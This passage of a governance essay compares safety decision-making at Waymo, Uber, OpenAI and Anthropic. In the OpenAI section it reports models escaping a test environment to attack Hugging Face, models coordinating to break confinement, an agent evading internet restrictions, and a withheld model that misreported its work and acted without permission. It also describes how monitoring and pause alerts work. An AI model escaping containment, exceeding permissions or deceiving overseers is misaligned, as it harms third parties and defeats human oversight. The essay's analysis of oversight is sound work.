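Neither paper says which changes get a lighter review. Webb and colleagues include any software upgrade in the review process, with the most detailed review for the step to driverless operation. Future Transport-News, a trade publication, mentions only "major software upgrades" in its summary of the 2025 paper. Waymo's school-bus recall shows that the company has a quicker route for urgent repairs, which presumably cannot wait for twelve full reports.

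It is also unclear how Waymo handles disagreement. If a risk stays above "very low" after safeguards, it becomes an *escalated issue*, which needs review, approval and a deadline for resolving it. But the papers do not describe what an owner can do if the steering committee recommends a release over their objection. A NASA engineer in that position can take a formal dissent as far as the Administrator. Waymo gives its senior leaders direct access to the technical experts, but this helps only if the leaders think to consult them.

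Waymo also does not describe a technical authority outside line management. The product executives on the Safety Board have reasons to want a release to go out. The most independent people in the process are the safety specialists who write Waymo's safety case. They did not develop the methods they examine, and another internal reviewer checks their work for bias. They test whether the approval process is sound, but the papers do not describe them as having a veto over a release.

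Waymo also withholds the targets. Favarò and colleagues argue that companies and regulators must first agree on what to measure, and Waymo (2025) says the industry has no consensus on how to show that a driverless car is ready. The papers don't report how many releases the Safety Board has approved, delayed or refused.

### Uber's test programme before the 2018 crash

Uber's self-driving division had few of these roles. On 18 March 2018, one of its test cars struck and killed a 49-year-old pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. An operator sat behind the wheel to take over if the system failed, but she was watching a video on a mobile device, according to Fortune (2019).

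The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, named her distraction as the immediate cause, but its investigation concentrated on the division's inadequate safety culture. ISHN, a safety trade magazine, reported that the agency found that poor risk assessment, ineffective supervision of operators and a failure to address their tendency to trust the automation too much had contributed.

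The division had no safety manager, no separate operational safety unit and no formal safety plan, according to NTSB documents quoted in IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude*. Its policy was to spot-check camera footage of its operators, but it could not give investigators any record of checking for phone use. It originally put two people in each car, but cut this to one in October 2017. That cut was as much a safety decision as any software change, because it removed the colleague who might have noticed the video.

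Days before Uber's fatal self-driving car crash, operations manager Robbie Miller emailed an 890-word safety warning to the division's head, other executives and lawyers, according to press reports retold in *Fatal Uber Self-Driving Car Accident Could Have Been Prevented, Says Former Manager* (Corbett, 2018). At Waymo, such a warning should reach a committee whose job is to act on it. This comparison is somewhat biased in Waymo's favour, because investigators examined Uber's records after a death, while most of what outsiders know about Waymo's process comes from Waymo.

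Uber told investigators that its newer software would have recognised the pedestrian and started braking more than four seconds before impact. The NTSB still recommended that the division complete a safety management system, since better software would not make up for the lack of supervision.

### Crash rates and the school-bus recall

Waymo's overall safety record looks good. In December 2025, the company claimed that its cars had 91% fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers in the cities where it operates, and 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians. NPR's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* (2025) reports these figures without explaining how they were calculated, but adds that independent analyses by Ars Technica and the newsletter Understanding AI support the claim that the cars are safer. Earlier studies by Waymo researchers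 compared its crashes per mile with benchmarks for human drivers based partly on police reports.

These figures average over many versions of the software, so they are weak evidence of how well Waymo reviewed any one of them. A release can lower the total number of crashes and still introduce a new danger, as happened in the autumn of 2025.

Waymo's cars had a feature that kept them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. A release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the software predicted what other road users would do. Together, these sometimes made a car that had stopped for a school bus calculate that it was in the bus's way and drive on while children might still be crossing. Waymo explained this in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), its recall filing with the US vehicle safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). The older feature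 had not caused this before. Perrow had this kind of interaction in mind, and a review that focuses on what is new in a release can easily miss it.

If Waymo followed its published process, the Safety Board approved the August release against criteria that included obeying traffic rules. The filing does not show whether anyone had tested beforehand how the software handled stopped school buses, or what the results were.

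Waymo's monitoring recorded the first known case of a car passing a stopped school bus on 22 September, and its engineers identified the cause in October, after such incidents became more frequent. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) records that the agency opened an investigation on 17 October because of media reports. On 30 October, the Field Safety Committee decided to send out a repair without waiting for the next scheduled release, and every affected car had it by 17 November. The Safety Board decided on a recall on 2 December, after looking at how often human drivers pass school buses. The recall covered 3,067 vehicles, all of them already repaired, so it mainly put the fault and the remedy on the public record.

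The school district in Austin, Texas, counted 19 incidents. In one, a student who had just crossed in front of the car was still in the road. The district asked Waymo to stop operating from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m., according to KSAT's *Waymo recalls certain models after reports of vehicles not stopping* (2025). The district said Waymo refused, according to CBT News. Five of the incidents happened after Waymo wrote to the district on 5 November to reassure it about the company's software updates (Transport Topics' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems*). Some of the cars in those five incidents may not yet have received the repair.

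Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, said the updates had made the cars better than human drivers at this task. Then, on 12 January 2026, another Waymo car stopped for a school bus in Austin and asked a remote assistant in Michigan whether the bus had its signals on. The assistant wrongly answered no, and the car drove past. Five other vehicles passed the bus, and nobody was hurt, according to the preliminary account in NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026).

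In 2020, Webb and colleagues wrote that the cars did not need remote help with anything safety-critical. In this incident, however, the car stopped correctly, a remote assistant gave it a wrong answer, and it then made an illegal pass. Waymo reviews its operations separately from its driving software, and the incident suggests that the operations review has to cover what remote staff can see, which questions the car sends them, and whether one wrong answer should be enough to set the car moving.

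In November 2026, NHTSA began examining whether the school-bus repair had worked, because most of the violations it knew of happened after Waymo said it had repaired every car. Waymo replied that it had received no citations since March (The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*). That is encouraging, though the period includes the summer holidays and a car can illegally pass a school bus without being cited.

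### Quick restrictions and slower recalls

Two more recalls in 2026, one concerning flooded roads and the other freeway construction zones, show how Waymo divides decisions once a release is in use. The dates come from NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) and *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026).

| Fault | First response | Safety Board decides on recall | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
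| Driving past stopped school buses | Repair ordered 30 October 2025, 38 days after the first known case | 2 December 2025 | In all affected cars by 17 November 2025 |
| Slowing but not stopping for deep water on faster roads | Limits on where and when cars drive, the same day (20 April 2026) | 24 April 2026 | Final repair still in development on 6 May 2026 |
| Entering freeway construction zones | Freeway limits after six cases in Phoenix in April 2026, and again on 19 May, the day after seven cars did it near San Francisco | 8 June 2026, after asking for more data on 1 June | Software updates from 16 June 2026; freeway driving resumed from 25 June |

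In the flood and freeway cases, Waymo restricted its cars first and left the Safety Board to decide on the recall later. This was sensible because a restriction is easy to lift and a car can usually take another road. Waymo did not restrict its cars in the same way around school buses. The filings contain no explanation, but school buses use ordinary streets at the busiest times of day, so Waymo would have lost much more business by avoiding them than by avoiding flooded roads.

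In the freeway case, Waymo's first response was too narrow. Cars in Phoenix had driven past signs for planned ramp closures, and Waymo lifted its restrictions after improving how it tracked such closures and responded to them. Cars near San Francisco later drove between cones into closed lanes, partly because the software gave more weight to avoiding other hazards. Waymo then kept its cars off freeways until it had dealt with the causes.

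The flood and freeway recalls both cover software going back to March 2022. If the faults were there throughout, the Safety Board repeatedly approved releases that contained them. Simulated scenarios test only the dangers somebody has thought to include, so Waymo depends on its monitoring to find the others, and it may not find a danger until a car has encountered it on the road.

Roads & Bridges' *Why Did Waymo Pull Its Robotaxis Off Highways?* counts the freeway recall as Waymo's sixth. This number is hard to interpret, because a company that looks harder for faults, or reports them more readily, will have more recalls. NHTSA is also investigating a January 2026 collision in which a Waymo car struck a child near a school in Santa Monica, California. Waymo reported minor injuries, and NHTSA wants to know whether the car was cautious enough for the place and time of day. Neither one collision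 nor a low crash rate can show how strict the approval process is. It would help if Waymo published how many releases its Safety Board had refused or restricted, and how often cars on the road had missed the targets used to approve their software.

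## OpenAI: safety teams moved into research, then vetoes added to training

Waymo's Safety Board judges new software before the cars use it on public roads. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, also built its safety structure around the release of new products, but learned in 2026 that some of its most dangerous decisions came earlier. It is a *frontier AI developer*, meaning that it trains the most capable general-purpose AI models, and these can now do harm while the company is still training and testing them. In July 2026, OpenAI models attacked another company during an evaluation. OpenAI moved its safety teams into its research organisation the same month, and by the end of September it had drafted rules that would let any one of several senior people veto a training run.

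### How OpenAI decides on a release

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) is the main document on who makes safety decisions at the company. It covers only *severe harm*, which OpenAI defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars. The company tracks three AI abilities that could lead to harm on that scale: helping people make biological or chemical weapons, carrying out cyberattacks, and speeding up AI research.

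Each ability has two thresholds. A model at the *High* threshold makes an existing danger significantly worse, and OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before releasing it. A model at the *Critical* threshold creates an unprecedented danger, so OpenAI must have safeguards while it is still developing the model.

Suppose OpenAI has a new model that is unusually good at finding security holes. Staff run automated tests and send the results to the Safety Advisory Group, which is made up of leaders from different parts of the company. The group decides whether the model has crossed a threshold, or asks for deeper tests, such as having specialists try to misuse it. If the model has reached the High threshold, staff write a second report on how it could cause severe harm, how well each safeguard worked in testing, and how much risk remains. The group can then recommend release, ask for more evidence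 or propose stronger safeguards. The chief executive, or someone they designate, makes the decision and accepts the remaining risk.

Under this procedure, one identifiable person accepts the risk. But OpenAI's leadership appoints the advisory group's chair and its members, who serve one-year terms. It can also decide without the group, which has no power to "filibuster". OpenAI's chief executive can accept a risk without anyone's concurrence, whereas a NASA programme manager cannot accept a serious risk to people until the technical authorities concur.

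The leadership also decides on changes to the framework, after the Safety Advisory Group reviews them and makes a recommendation, as it does for other decisions. One existing clause works much like a waiver. If a competitor releases a comparably dangerous model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own, provided it says so publicly, stays more protective than the competitor and judges that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk.

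### Who can block a release

Accounts of the board's role differ. OpenAI set out the first version of this process in December 2023, after the board briefly removed Sam Altman as chief executive. According to Entrepreneur's *OpenAI Introduces New Governance Model for AI Safety Oversight*, the board could withhold a model that the leadership considered safe. In 2024 OpenAI announced that its Safety and Security Committee would become an independent board committee. The Dutch technology site Tweakers reported in *OpenAI versterkt toezicht met interne commissie die AI-releases kan blokkeren* that the committee could delay a release until the model met safety criteria.

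The 2025 framework gives the committee less power. The committee can review decisions and demand reports, but only the full board can reverse a decision.

| Who | Role in a release | Power to block it |
|---|---|---|
| Safety Advisory Group | Assesses the model and its safeguards and makes a recommendation | None |
| Chief executive or designated person | Makes the final decision and accepts the remaining risk | Full, unless the board intervenes |
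| Safety and Security Committee | Reviews decisions and can require reports | A power to delay, as announced in 2024; only review, in the 2025 framework |
| Board of directors | Oversees the leadership | Can reverse a decision or order a different course |

Under the framework, then, nobody below the chief executive can block a release, and releases do not need approval from anyone above the chief executive. Press reports that give the committee the final say describe an optional power, which the committee or the full board may use after looking into a decision.

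OpenAI's later *Frontier Governance Framework* does not change this arrangement. It explains how the company meets new laws in California and the European Union, and OpenAI (2026) presented it on 28 May as a supplement to the Preparedness Framework. It sets a lower threshold for harm, starting at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident. OpenAI must also record why it considers a model's remaining risk acceptable and what could invalidate that reasoning. The Safety and Security Committee oversees important changes to the document, and the board of OpenAI's Irish subsidiary oversees the risks for European purposes.

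OpenAI's commitments to state attorneys general may constrain it more, since its leadership cannot amend them alone. The company made them when it restructured its business, which a nonprofit foundation had controlled. Not For Private Gain (2026), a group campaigning over that restructuring, says the attorneys general secured commitments on exactly the kinds of safety and security decisions that preceded the July attack. It describes these decisions as the narrow domain in which the nonprofit kept total control. The group has an interest in reading the commitments broadly, but if it is right, the nonprofit's directors had authority over how OpenAI tested its models as well as what it released.

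### Safety moves into research

Johannes Heidecke, who led safety at OpenAI, left in July 2026, shortly after the company released its GPT-5.6 model. Saachi Jain took over on an interim basis. The safety department now reports to Mia Glaese, whose job expanded to vice-president of research and safety. According to *Yapay zeka devinde yeni sarsıntı*, a report in the Turkish newspaper Yeniçağ, chief research officer Mark Chen considered moving safety into research vital because it would give safety engineers a say much earlier in model development, product design and launch decisions. OpenAI kept the separate post of head of preparedness.

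On 17 August, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the Preparedness team, which tested whether its models could help someone carry out a biological or cyber attack. OpenAI denied disbanding it. The business blogger Goryachev (2026) writes that the company had recruited the team's leader, Dylan Scandinaro, from its rival Anthropic only in February. The Financial Times and OpenAI agree that different people are now responsible for different risks. Senior staff in separate teams run the biological and cyber evaluations. Whether anyone still looks at the risks together matters more than whether "disbanded" is the right word.

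Boeing's 737 MAX shows why that might matter, because several groups at the FAA each knew something about the aircraft's new software but nobody was in charge of the certification as a whole. A model that attacks a computer network without being told to also involves several specialities, since the danger depends on its hacking ability, its tendency to exceed instructions and the security of the systems around it. A specialist in any one of these could reasonably conclude that the problem was someone else's responsibility.

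The main argument for placing safety engineers with researchers is that they can object early, while a change still takes little work. A model acquires much of its behaviour in training, when researchers decide what to reward. If a reviewer finds just before release that the model deceives its users, OpenAI may have to repeat months of work and will face strong pressure to release the model anyway.

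An independent authority would also have less to enforce at OpenAI than at NASA, where warrant holders ruled on written requirements that engineers had tested over decades. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, said in WBOI's *OpenAI stops training latests models, citing safety concerns* (2026) that there is no settled science of how to develop AI safely and that all the companies are improvising. People outside research might struggle to judge whether a new training method is dangerous, or even to know what to ask for.

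Toner also described the companies as locked in a race, which is the main reason to want a separate reporting line for safety. Glaese is responsible for both research and safety, so she has to settle conflicts between them, as the leader of the Nimrod team had to settle conflicts between cost and airworthiness. Even if her judgement is excellent, a safety engineer who disagrees with her has no obvious person to appeal to except her superiors.

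David Robinson, who led the writing of the safety reports OpenAI publishes with its models, left the company in the autumn and criticised its pace. In Engadget's *Former OpenAI employee says AI should be regulated like nuclear power plants*, he calls for the layers of redundancy found in nuclear plants and busy airports. A second layer adds little if its staff have the same boss and the same deadline as the first layer's.

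NASA partly combined closeness with independence by placing its technical authorities near the projects but outside the project managers' control. In July OpenAI moved its safety staff closer to the work, but the published accounts of the reorganisation describe no comparable protection for their independence. The guidelines it issued in September provided some of that protection.

### The attack on Hugging Face

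In July 2026, OpenAI models broke out of their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, though nobody had instructed them to.

Early signs of trouble had appeared in May, but OpenAI recognised their significance only in July. Frenkel, Volz and Freedman (2026) reported in the New York Times article *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security* that two employees had emailed senior executives months before the attack to say that OpenAI was not adequately monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives answered that testing had to proceed as quickly as possible so that the models could come out on time. According to the employees, OpenAI added no further security measures.

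The executives' reply was a safety decision, because they accepted a risk to keep to a schedule. The 2025 framework did not clearly require anyone to treat it as one. OpenAI had written the framework mainly for deployments, and used evaluations to find out how dangerous a model was. The framework had some rules for *internal deployment*, the use of a model inside the company that built it, and OpenAI could examine a model during development if it expected severe risks. But the framework gave nobody the specific job of deciding whether an evaluation was itself safe to run. A break-in at one company would also have fallen far below the framework's thresholds for severe harm.

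Altman has since acknowledged, in Business Today's *‘No amount of US pressure should justify recklessness’*, that earlier frameworks, including OpenAI's, concentrated on the risks of deploying finished models. He says companies now need to examine what happens during development.

The campaigners at Not For Private Gain list the decisions that OpenAI's employees made. They had to decide how to test a model whose abilities nobody yet knew and whether to supervise it, then what to do when they discovered models coordinating to escape their confinement, and how soon to resume work after a partial fix. A team close to the work can make each of these decisions sensibly and still miss the pattern. NASA's managers had likewise treated each loss of foam as a maintenance matter. In both organisations, people saw a warning, but no rule made anyone responsible for deciding what to do about it.

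OpenAI was also slow to notice what was happening. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and according to OpenAI's technical report of August 2026, the company discovered on 20 July that its agents were probably responsible. OpenAI already monitored the work it considered riskiest, such as coding agents used by its staff and its most advanced training runs. But it did not monitor every training or test run in which a model could use tools, so nobody could have used stop authority on the unmonitored runs.

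Sam Altman, who formally accepts risk at OpenAI, may have had little part in these choices. Employees told Frenkel and colleagues that Greg Brockman, the president, and Dane Stuckey, the chief information security officer, made many of the day-to-day security decisions, and that Altman was not closely involved. Such delegation is ordinary, but it would have been safer with stated limits on which risks the two men could accept without him.

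In November 2026, California sued OpenAI. The state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, alleged that the attack was one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control, and blamed a culture that put growth ahead of safety, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. The account of the ignored emails is more specific than these allegations, and the reporters saw the messages themselves. The executives set the warnings aside months before the attack, so the July reorganisation cannot have been the reason.

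### The August pauses

OpenAI first responded by stopping any run on its research computers in which a frontier model could execute code or use tools that reached the internet. It soon restored a more limited way of running code, then examined the other workloads one at a time before letting them resume.

On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announced wider pauses in *reinforcement learning*, a stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and is rewarded for success. The company had stopped this training for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It kept its largest planned run on hold while it tested the safeguards in smaller runs, and restarted the large run on 28 August.

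Separately, OpenAI determined on 7 August that a model called Astra might have reached the Critical threshold for cyberattacks. It imposed its strictest security rules on all work with the model, and eleven days later a significant number of training and test runs were still on hold because they did not yet meet those rules. The Preparedness Framework calls for halting further development at this threshold until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI let some work on Astra continue under the new rules and began releasing the model in early September. That may be consistent with the framework, but OpenAI wrote the rule, chose the safeguards and judged them adequate.

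The company also changed how it responds when its monitoring system flags suspicious activity. Automated detectors check a model's internal activity as it produces each piece of text, and pass suspicious cases to more powerful automated investigators. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes. If the alert concerns a likely breach of a critical security boundary, the system pages the safety, security and research teams, who have another 30 minutes to show that it is a false alarm. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

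A model might therefore keep running for about an hour after the system first flags it, which is a long time for software that works quickly. The default is still an improvement, because doubt now favours stopping, which it did not for NASA's engineers during the Columbia and Starliner flights. The company estimates that this monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers, so the company will have a continuing incentive to cut back on monitoring.

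The August pauses were expensive, and they show that OpenAI's leaders were able and willing to stop valuable work. They are weaker evidence that anyone lower down could have done so. *Who Can Say No?* (McKee, 2026) argues that AI stays under control only if somebody can notice a serious problem, contest the decision behind it, halt the system and undo what it did. That person must also stand to lose something by not acting. McKee also wants proof that someone has used or tested the stop. OpenAI had met that last condition by August. The two employees who emailed the executives had detected a problem and challenged a decision, but they could not stop anything.

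### A safety case before training

On 28 September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to write structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. The company would like these to become full safety cases like those used in aviation and nuclear power, but calls this an aspiration because each new level of AI ability brings surprises. 卜's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese report on the financial news site Wallstreetcn, gives the operating rules in detail.

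Suppose a research team wants to start a long run that should make a model much better at computer security. Under the guidelines, the process would go as follows:

1. The team writes a safety case. It explains how training will discourage harmful behaviour, how the test environment will contain the model and how monitors will detect trouble.
2. Another member of staff writes a *dissent report*, which looks for holes in the argument and gives an independent estimate of the risk. The team has to respond.
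3. Senior leaders review the case. They include the head or a vice-president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist, and each of them can veto the run.
4. If nobody acknowledges a priority alert within a set time during the run, training pauses automatically.
5. If someone finds a problem that could invalidate the safety case, such as a new security hole, OpenAI immediately starts a prepared plan for pausing every affected run.

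The dissent report makes disagreement part of someone's job. An employee who objects unprompted may look obstructive, especially near a deadline, but someone assigned to write a dissent report has failed if it contains no criticism. Naval Reactors applies the same principle when its managers raise objections that nobody else has. The reports could still become a formality if the same few people write them every month and the training teams learn which answers satisfy the reviewers.

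The vetoes are a larger change. The Safety Advisory Group can only make recommendations, mainly about releases, whereas each of these reviewers could stop a model before it acquires a dangerous ability. However, the reviewers are not very independent of the work. Research leaders and the chief scientist want training to succeed, and since July the safety department has reported to the vice-president of research and safety. If both Glaese and her head of safety review a run, the head of safety may have to veto it when Glaese, her manager, supports it.

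It is also unclear whether a veto binds the chief executive. The Preparedness Framework leaves all final decisions to the leadership, and OpenAI's September announcement did not amend it. If Altman can overrule a reviewer, the veto still ensures that he does so knowingly, much as a NASA technical authority can escalate a dispute to the Administrator. If he can't, OpenAI has given three or more people a power that no one below the chief executive had before.

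The automatic pause removes some of the discretion that August's rule left to the people on call. An unacknowledged alert at three in the morning would stop the run even if everyone was asleep. But a tired engineer could acknowledge the alert and leave the run going, because acknowledging it does not require showing that it is false. The two rules work well together only if acknowledging an alert starts the 30-minute limit for resolving it.

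OpenAI also wants the senior leader of each run to answer personally for its safety case and for any incident, and to have this count in performance reviews. This gives the leader a reason to care about containment before something goes wrong, but it could also give them a reason to describe an incident as minor. The effect depends largely on whether OpenAI penalises people for having incidents or for hiding them, which the guidelines as reported do not specify. They do require OpenAI to keep records of the models' activity that nobody can alter, which would make concealment harder. Employees could ask to see the original records during an investigation, and OpenAI would publish the conclusions.

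Some critics doubt that safety cases can slow dangerous development. Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, objects that a company which blocks only dangerous deployments may slow down too late, and that its discoveries could leak even if it never releases the model. OpenAI's version partly avoids this objection because it applies before training. His other argument, which is harder to answer, is that nobody yet knows how to make a compelling case that a model capable enough to be dangerous is safe, so reviewers will rely on loose judgement under heavy pressure to approve. They could then formally approve a risky run, which is close to what Haddon-Cave called paper safety. A veto helps only if its holders are willing to say that the evidence is too weak.

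### What is in force

The August measures were already in effect when OpenAI announced them. They required monitoring of all reinforcement learning and evaluations in which models at or above the level of Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, used tools. Altman has said that OpenAI also prepares safety cases before certain training runs that it expects to increase a model's abilities significantly. The September proposal was broader and would cover every frontier run.

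OpenAI described the dissent reports, vetoes, automatic pauses and performance reviews as initial guidelines. It said it was putting them into practice and was still writing a framework to make them formal. It had not said how many training runs had gone through the full process or whether anyone had used a veto.

On 18 November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) described how a model needs a safety review to advance from one stage of its life to the next. A model starts in research, where staff train and test it in sealed environments. It then moves to internal deployment, where employees use it for practical work, and finally to customers. OpenAI relies most on containment in the first stage, when it knows least about how the model will behave, and more on the model's training as the model gains access to other systems.

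The company also said it believed frontier training should take place without live internet access, and that it had rebuilt its research systems to cut them off from it. Teams of its strongest models keep testing the barriers by trying to break out. The company now monitors all internal deployments that use tools.

This fills much of the gap the July attack exposed, because moving a model into internal use becomes a separate decision. The new account is vaguer about who makes that decision. OpenAI writes that the Safety Advisory Group "may" review the conclusions and the Safety and Security Committee may oversee them. A team could therefore pass a model from one stage to the next without either body looking at it, unless another rule requires them to.

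In late September, OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra, the successor to the model it had launched at the start of the month. Jain told the Wall Street Journal that the new version was more deceptive about what it had and hadn't done, and went ahead with tasks without asking permission. *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, an issue of the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter, includes her explanation. The week before it withheld the model, OpenAI had also paused training of its most capable models after an agent got through a gap in the company's internet restrictions and queried a public chatbot.

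Both decisions slowed OpenAI down in a competitive market, and the withheld model is the best public example of safety findings stopping a release there. But Altman described withholding it as part of the normal course of business, because users would not have liked the model. Safety staff and product managers wanted the same thing, so the case does not show who would have prevailed if the model had been deceptive and profitable.

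### Outside assessors

On 12 September, Altman pledged to give outside evaluators employee-like access, matching a promise by Anthropic. OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on 16 November. thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* sets out most of the terms.

| Assessor | What it will examine | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would notice | Six people for four months; OpenAI can request redactions |
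| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | One run only; a broader study of monitoring still needs agreement |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's tests for misbehaviour after training | Six weeks; cannot publish results on models used only inside OpenAI |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

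The assessors will see material that outsiders rarely get, including unreleased models, training data and monitoring records. METR can set its own priorities within its one run. OpenAI may not demand a redaction merely because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how a redaction affects its conclusions. These arrangements are considerably better than those for the investigation after the July attack. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), the three outside researchers in that investigation spent a total of six days at the company and had so much material to read that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents.

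Mother Jones nevertheless judges that the agreements fall short of Altman's pledge. OpenAI chooses which employees Apollo can interview and approves which models, documents and researchers Transluce can have access to. METR wrote in October that an evaluator would ideally have access to code and infrastructure comparable to an employee's. OpenAI acknowledges that METR's assessment is narrower than METR proposed. Mother Jones's parent company is suing OpenAI, so the magazine's tone calls for some caution. But thezvi, who welcomes the agreements as a first step, reaches the same conclusion about access.

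OpenAI has legitimate reasons to restrict outsiders' access, because a frontier model is valuable to thieves and foreign governments, and details of its weaknesses could help attackers. The company says that its protocols balance deep access against security and confidentiality, and that the assessors helped design them. It describes this as a first phase. These security concerns justify limiting what assessors can copy or publish more than they justify letting OpenAI choose the witnesses.

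The treatment of witnesses is especially sensitive because OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni. The dismissals became known in early October. OpenAI accused the three of sharing sensitive information, including with an outside review group, without following the proper procedures. They wrote to the board that they had acted within their duties. OpenAI replied that it does not dismiss people for raising concerns, according to *Cercetători concediați de OpenAI denunță riscurile legate de inteligența artificială*, a report by the Romanian news agency Mediafax.

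Outsiders cannot tell from this who was right. OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) asks employees to escalate safety concerns that ordinary discussion has not resolved, and forbids retaliation against them. But raising a concern inside the company is different from giving evidence to an outside assessor, and employees need to know exactly what they may share. After the dismissals, the cautious choice is to tell an assessor as little as possible. Apollo also cannot publish anything based on its conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo establishes it independently, although Apollo can report that OpenAI declined to attest.

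All three dismissed researchers criticised the November agreements for making it easy to hide things. Balesni recalled that in his last week he watched outside auditors negotiate for small improvements in access, and asked colleagues why they were having such conversations at all after Altman's public promise.

As thezvi points out, none of the four assessments is designed to check whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules. They examine models, tests and monitors, so they may show that a model is deceptive without showing whether a reviewer tried to veto its training. The September guidelines would come closer to checking compliance, because they would give auditors enough access to verify a safety case. OpenAI and Transluce also intend to carry out a second assessment over about eight weeks in early 2027. It would come closer too, because it would include information on how test results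 influence release decisions.

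## Anthropic: a policy revised in versions, with final say at the top

Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, has kept its main safety rules in one public document, the Responsible Scaling Policy, since September 2023 and has revised it eight times. For more than two years, the policy included a promise not to train or release dangerous models without adequate safeguards. Anthropic withdrew that promise in February 2026 but still slowed its own work later that year. Two people at the top of the company make the final decision on risk, much as OpenAI's chief executive does, but an outside trust elects most of the board above them.

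### From a new model to a decision

Under version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since 8 July, the central document is a *Risk Report*, which the company publishes every three to six months. It covers every model Anthropic has released. It also covers models used only inside the company if they could sabotage its work or automate its research to a significantly greater degree than models in earlier reports. Anthropic must explain in the report whether it thinks the benefits of its models justify their risks.

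Suppose Anthropic trains a model that is much better than its predecessors at running AI experiments. If it releases the model to the public, it must publish an analysis of the new risks without waiting for the next Risk Report. If it keeps the model for its own staff, it has 30 days to publish after deciding that the model is significantly more dangerous. Employees could therefore use the model for weeks before outsiders learn of the risk. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) also describes a review before internal deployment.

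The Risk Report itself goes through four steps:

1. Anthropic's specialists assess the risks and write a draft.
2. Colleagues look for weak methods and missing evidence, and outside experts usually comment as well.
3. The chief executive and the *Responsible Scaling Officer*, the member of staff in charge of carrying out the policy, read the draft and the criticism. They decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether development or release can go ahead.
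4. They send their decision, the report and the internal criticism to the board and to the *Long-Term Benefit Trust*, the outside body that elects most of the directors.

The board and the trust thus normally hear about a decision after the two officers have made it. The one exception concerns the argument that Anthropic's model adds little danger because other companies' models are already just as dangerous. If this argument plays a major role in the decision to go ahead, the board and the trust must both approve the report. The exception is well chosen, because a company in a race will find that argument tempting. But the policy does not specify who decides whether the argument played a major role, so presumably the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer do.

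The Responsible Scaling Officer matters most when a new model may be ready for release but the next Risk Report is months away. The officer approves decisions about particular models, checks large contracts against the policy and makes sure safety work has enough resources. The officer also interprets the policy and, with the chief executive, proposes changes to it. NASA has a set route for settling disputes between technical authorities and project managers, but Anthropic's policy has none for disputes between the officer and the chief executive. The policy also does not place the officer outside line management.

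Employees who think the company is breaking its own rules can complain anonymously to the Responsible Scaling Officer or to an executive who does not report to that officer. If the complaint is about the officer, it can go to a director. The board gets a summary of all complaints every quarter. At least 200 employees can read the full Risk Report, which lets them compare what the company publishes with what its leaders knew, though they cannot stop a release.

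### What each version changed

Anthropic (2023) described the first version as a public commitment. It covered catastrophes, with thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, that an AI model directly caused and that would not have happened without it. The policy set levels of safeguards and listed the controls required at each. A company following it would have to stop training if its models became more powerful before it had the controls for the next level. *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Long-Term Benefit Trust*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong that year, pointed out this implied duty to pause.

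Later versions tightened some rules and loosened others. The table draws on the change log in the current policy and on a comparison with version 3.0.

| Version | Tighter or clearer | Looser |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0, October 2024 | Written reports on abilities and safeguards; internal critics; more duties for the Responsible Scaling Officer; a new threshold for AI that speeds up AI research | Full tests every six months instead of three; less specific tests and controls |
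| 2.1, March 2025 | A new threshold for helping state weapons programmes | No promise to define the next level's tests in advance |
| 2.2, May 2025 | | Security standard no longer covers sophisticated insiders |
| 3.0, February 2026 | Risk Reports; a public roadmap of safety goals; outside review in some cases | No unconditional promise to hold back without adequate safeguards |
| 3.1, 2 April 2026 | Anthropic may pause even when no rule requires it | Feedback on Risk Reports need no longer come from "separate" reviewers (probably changed here) |
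| 3.2, 29 April 2026 | The trust can demand an outside review, approves the reviewers and gets regular briefings | |
| 3.4, July 2026 | Anthropic must disclose that it has made each redaction | Fewer employees see the full report, which may describe the company as it was 30 days earlier |

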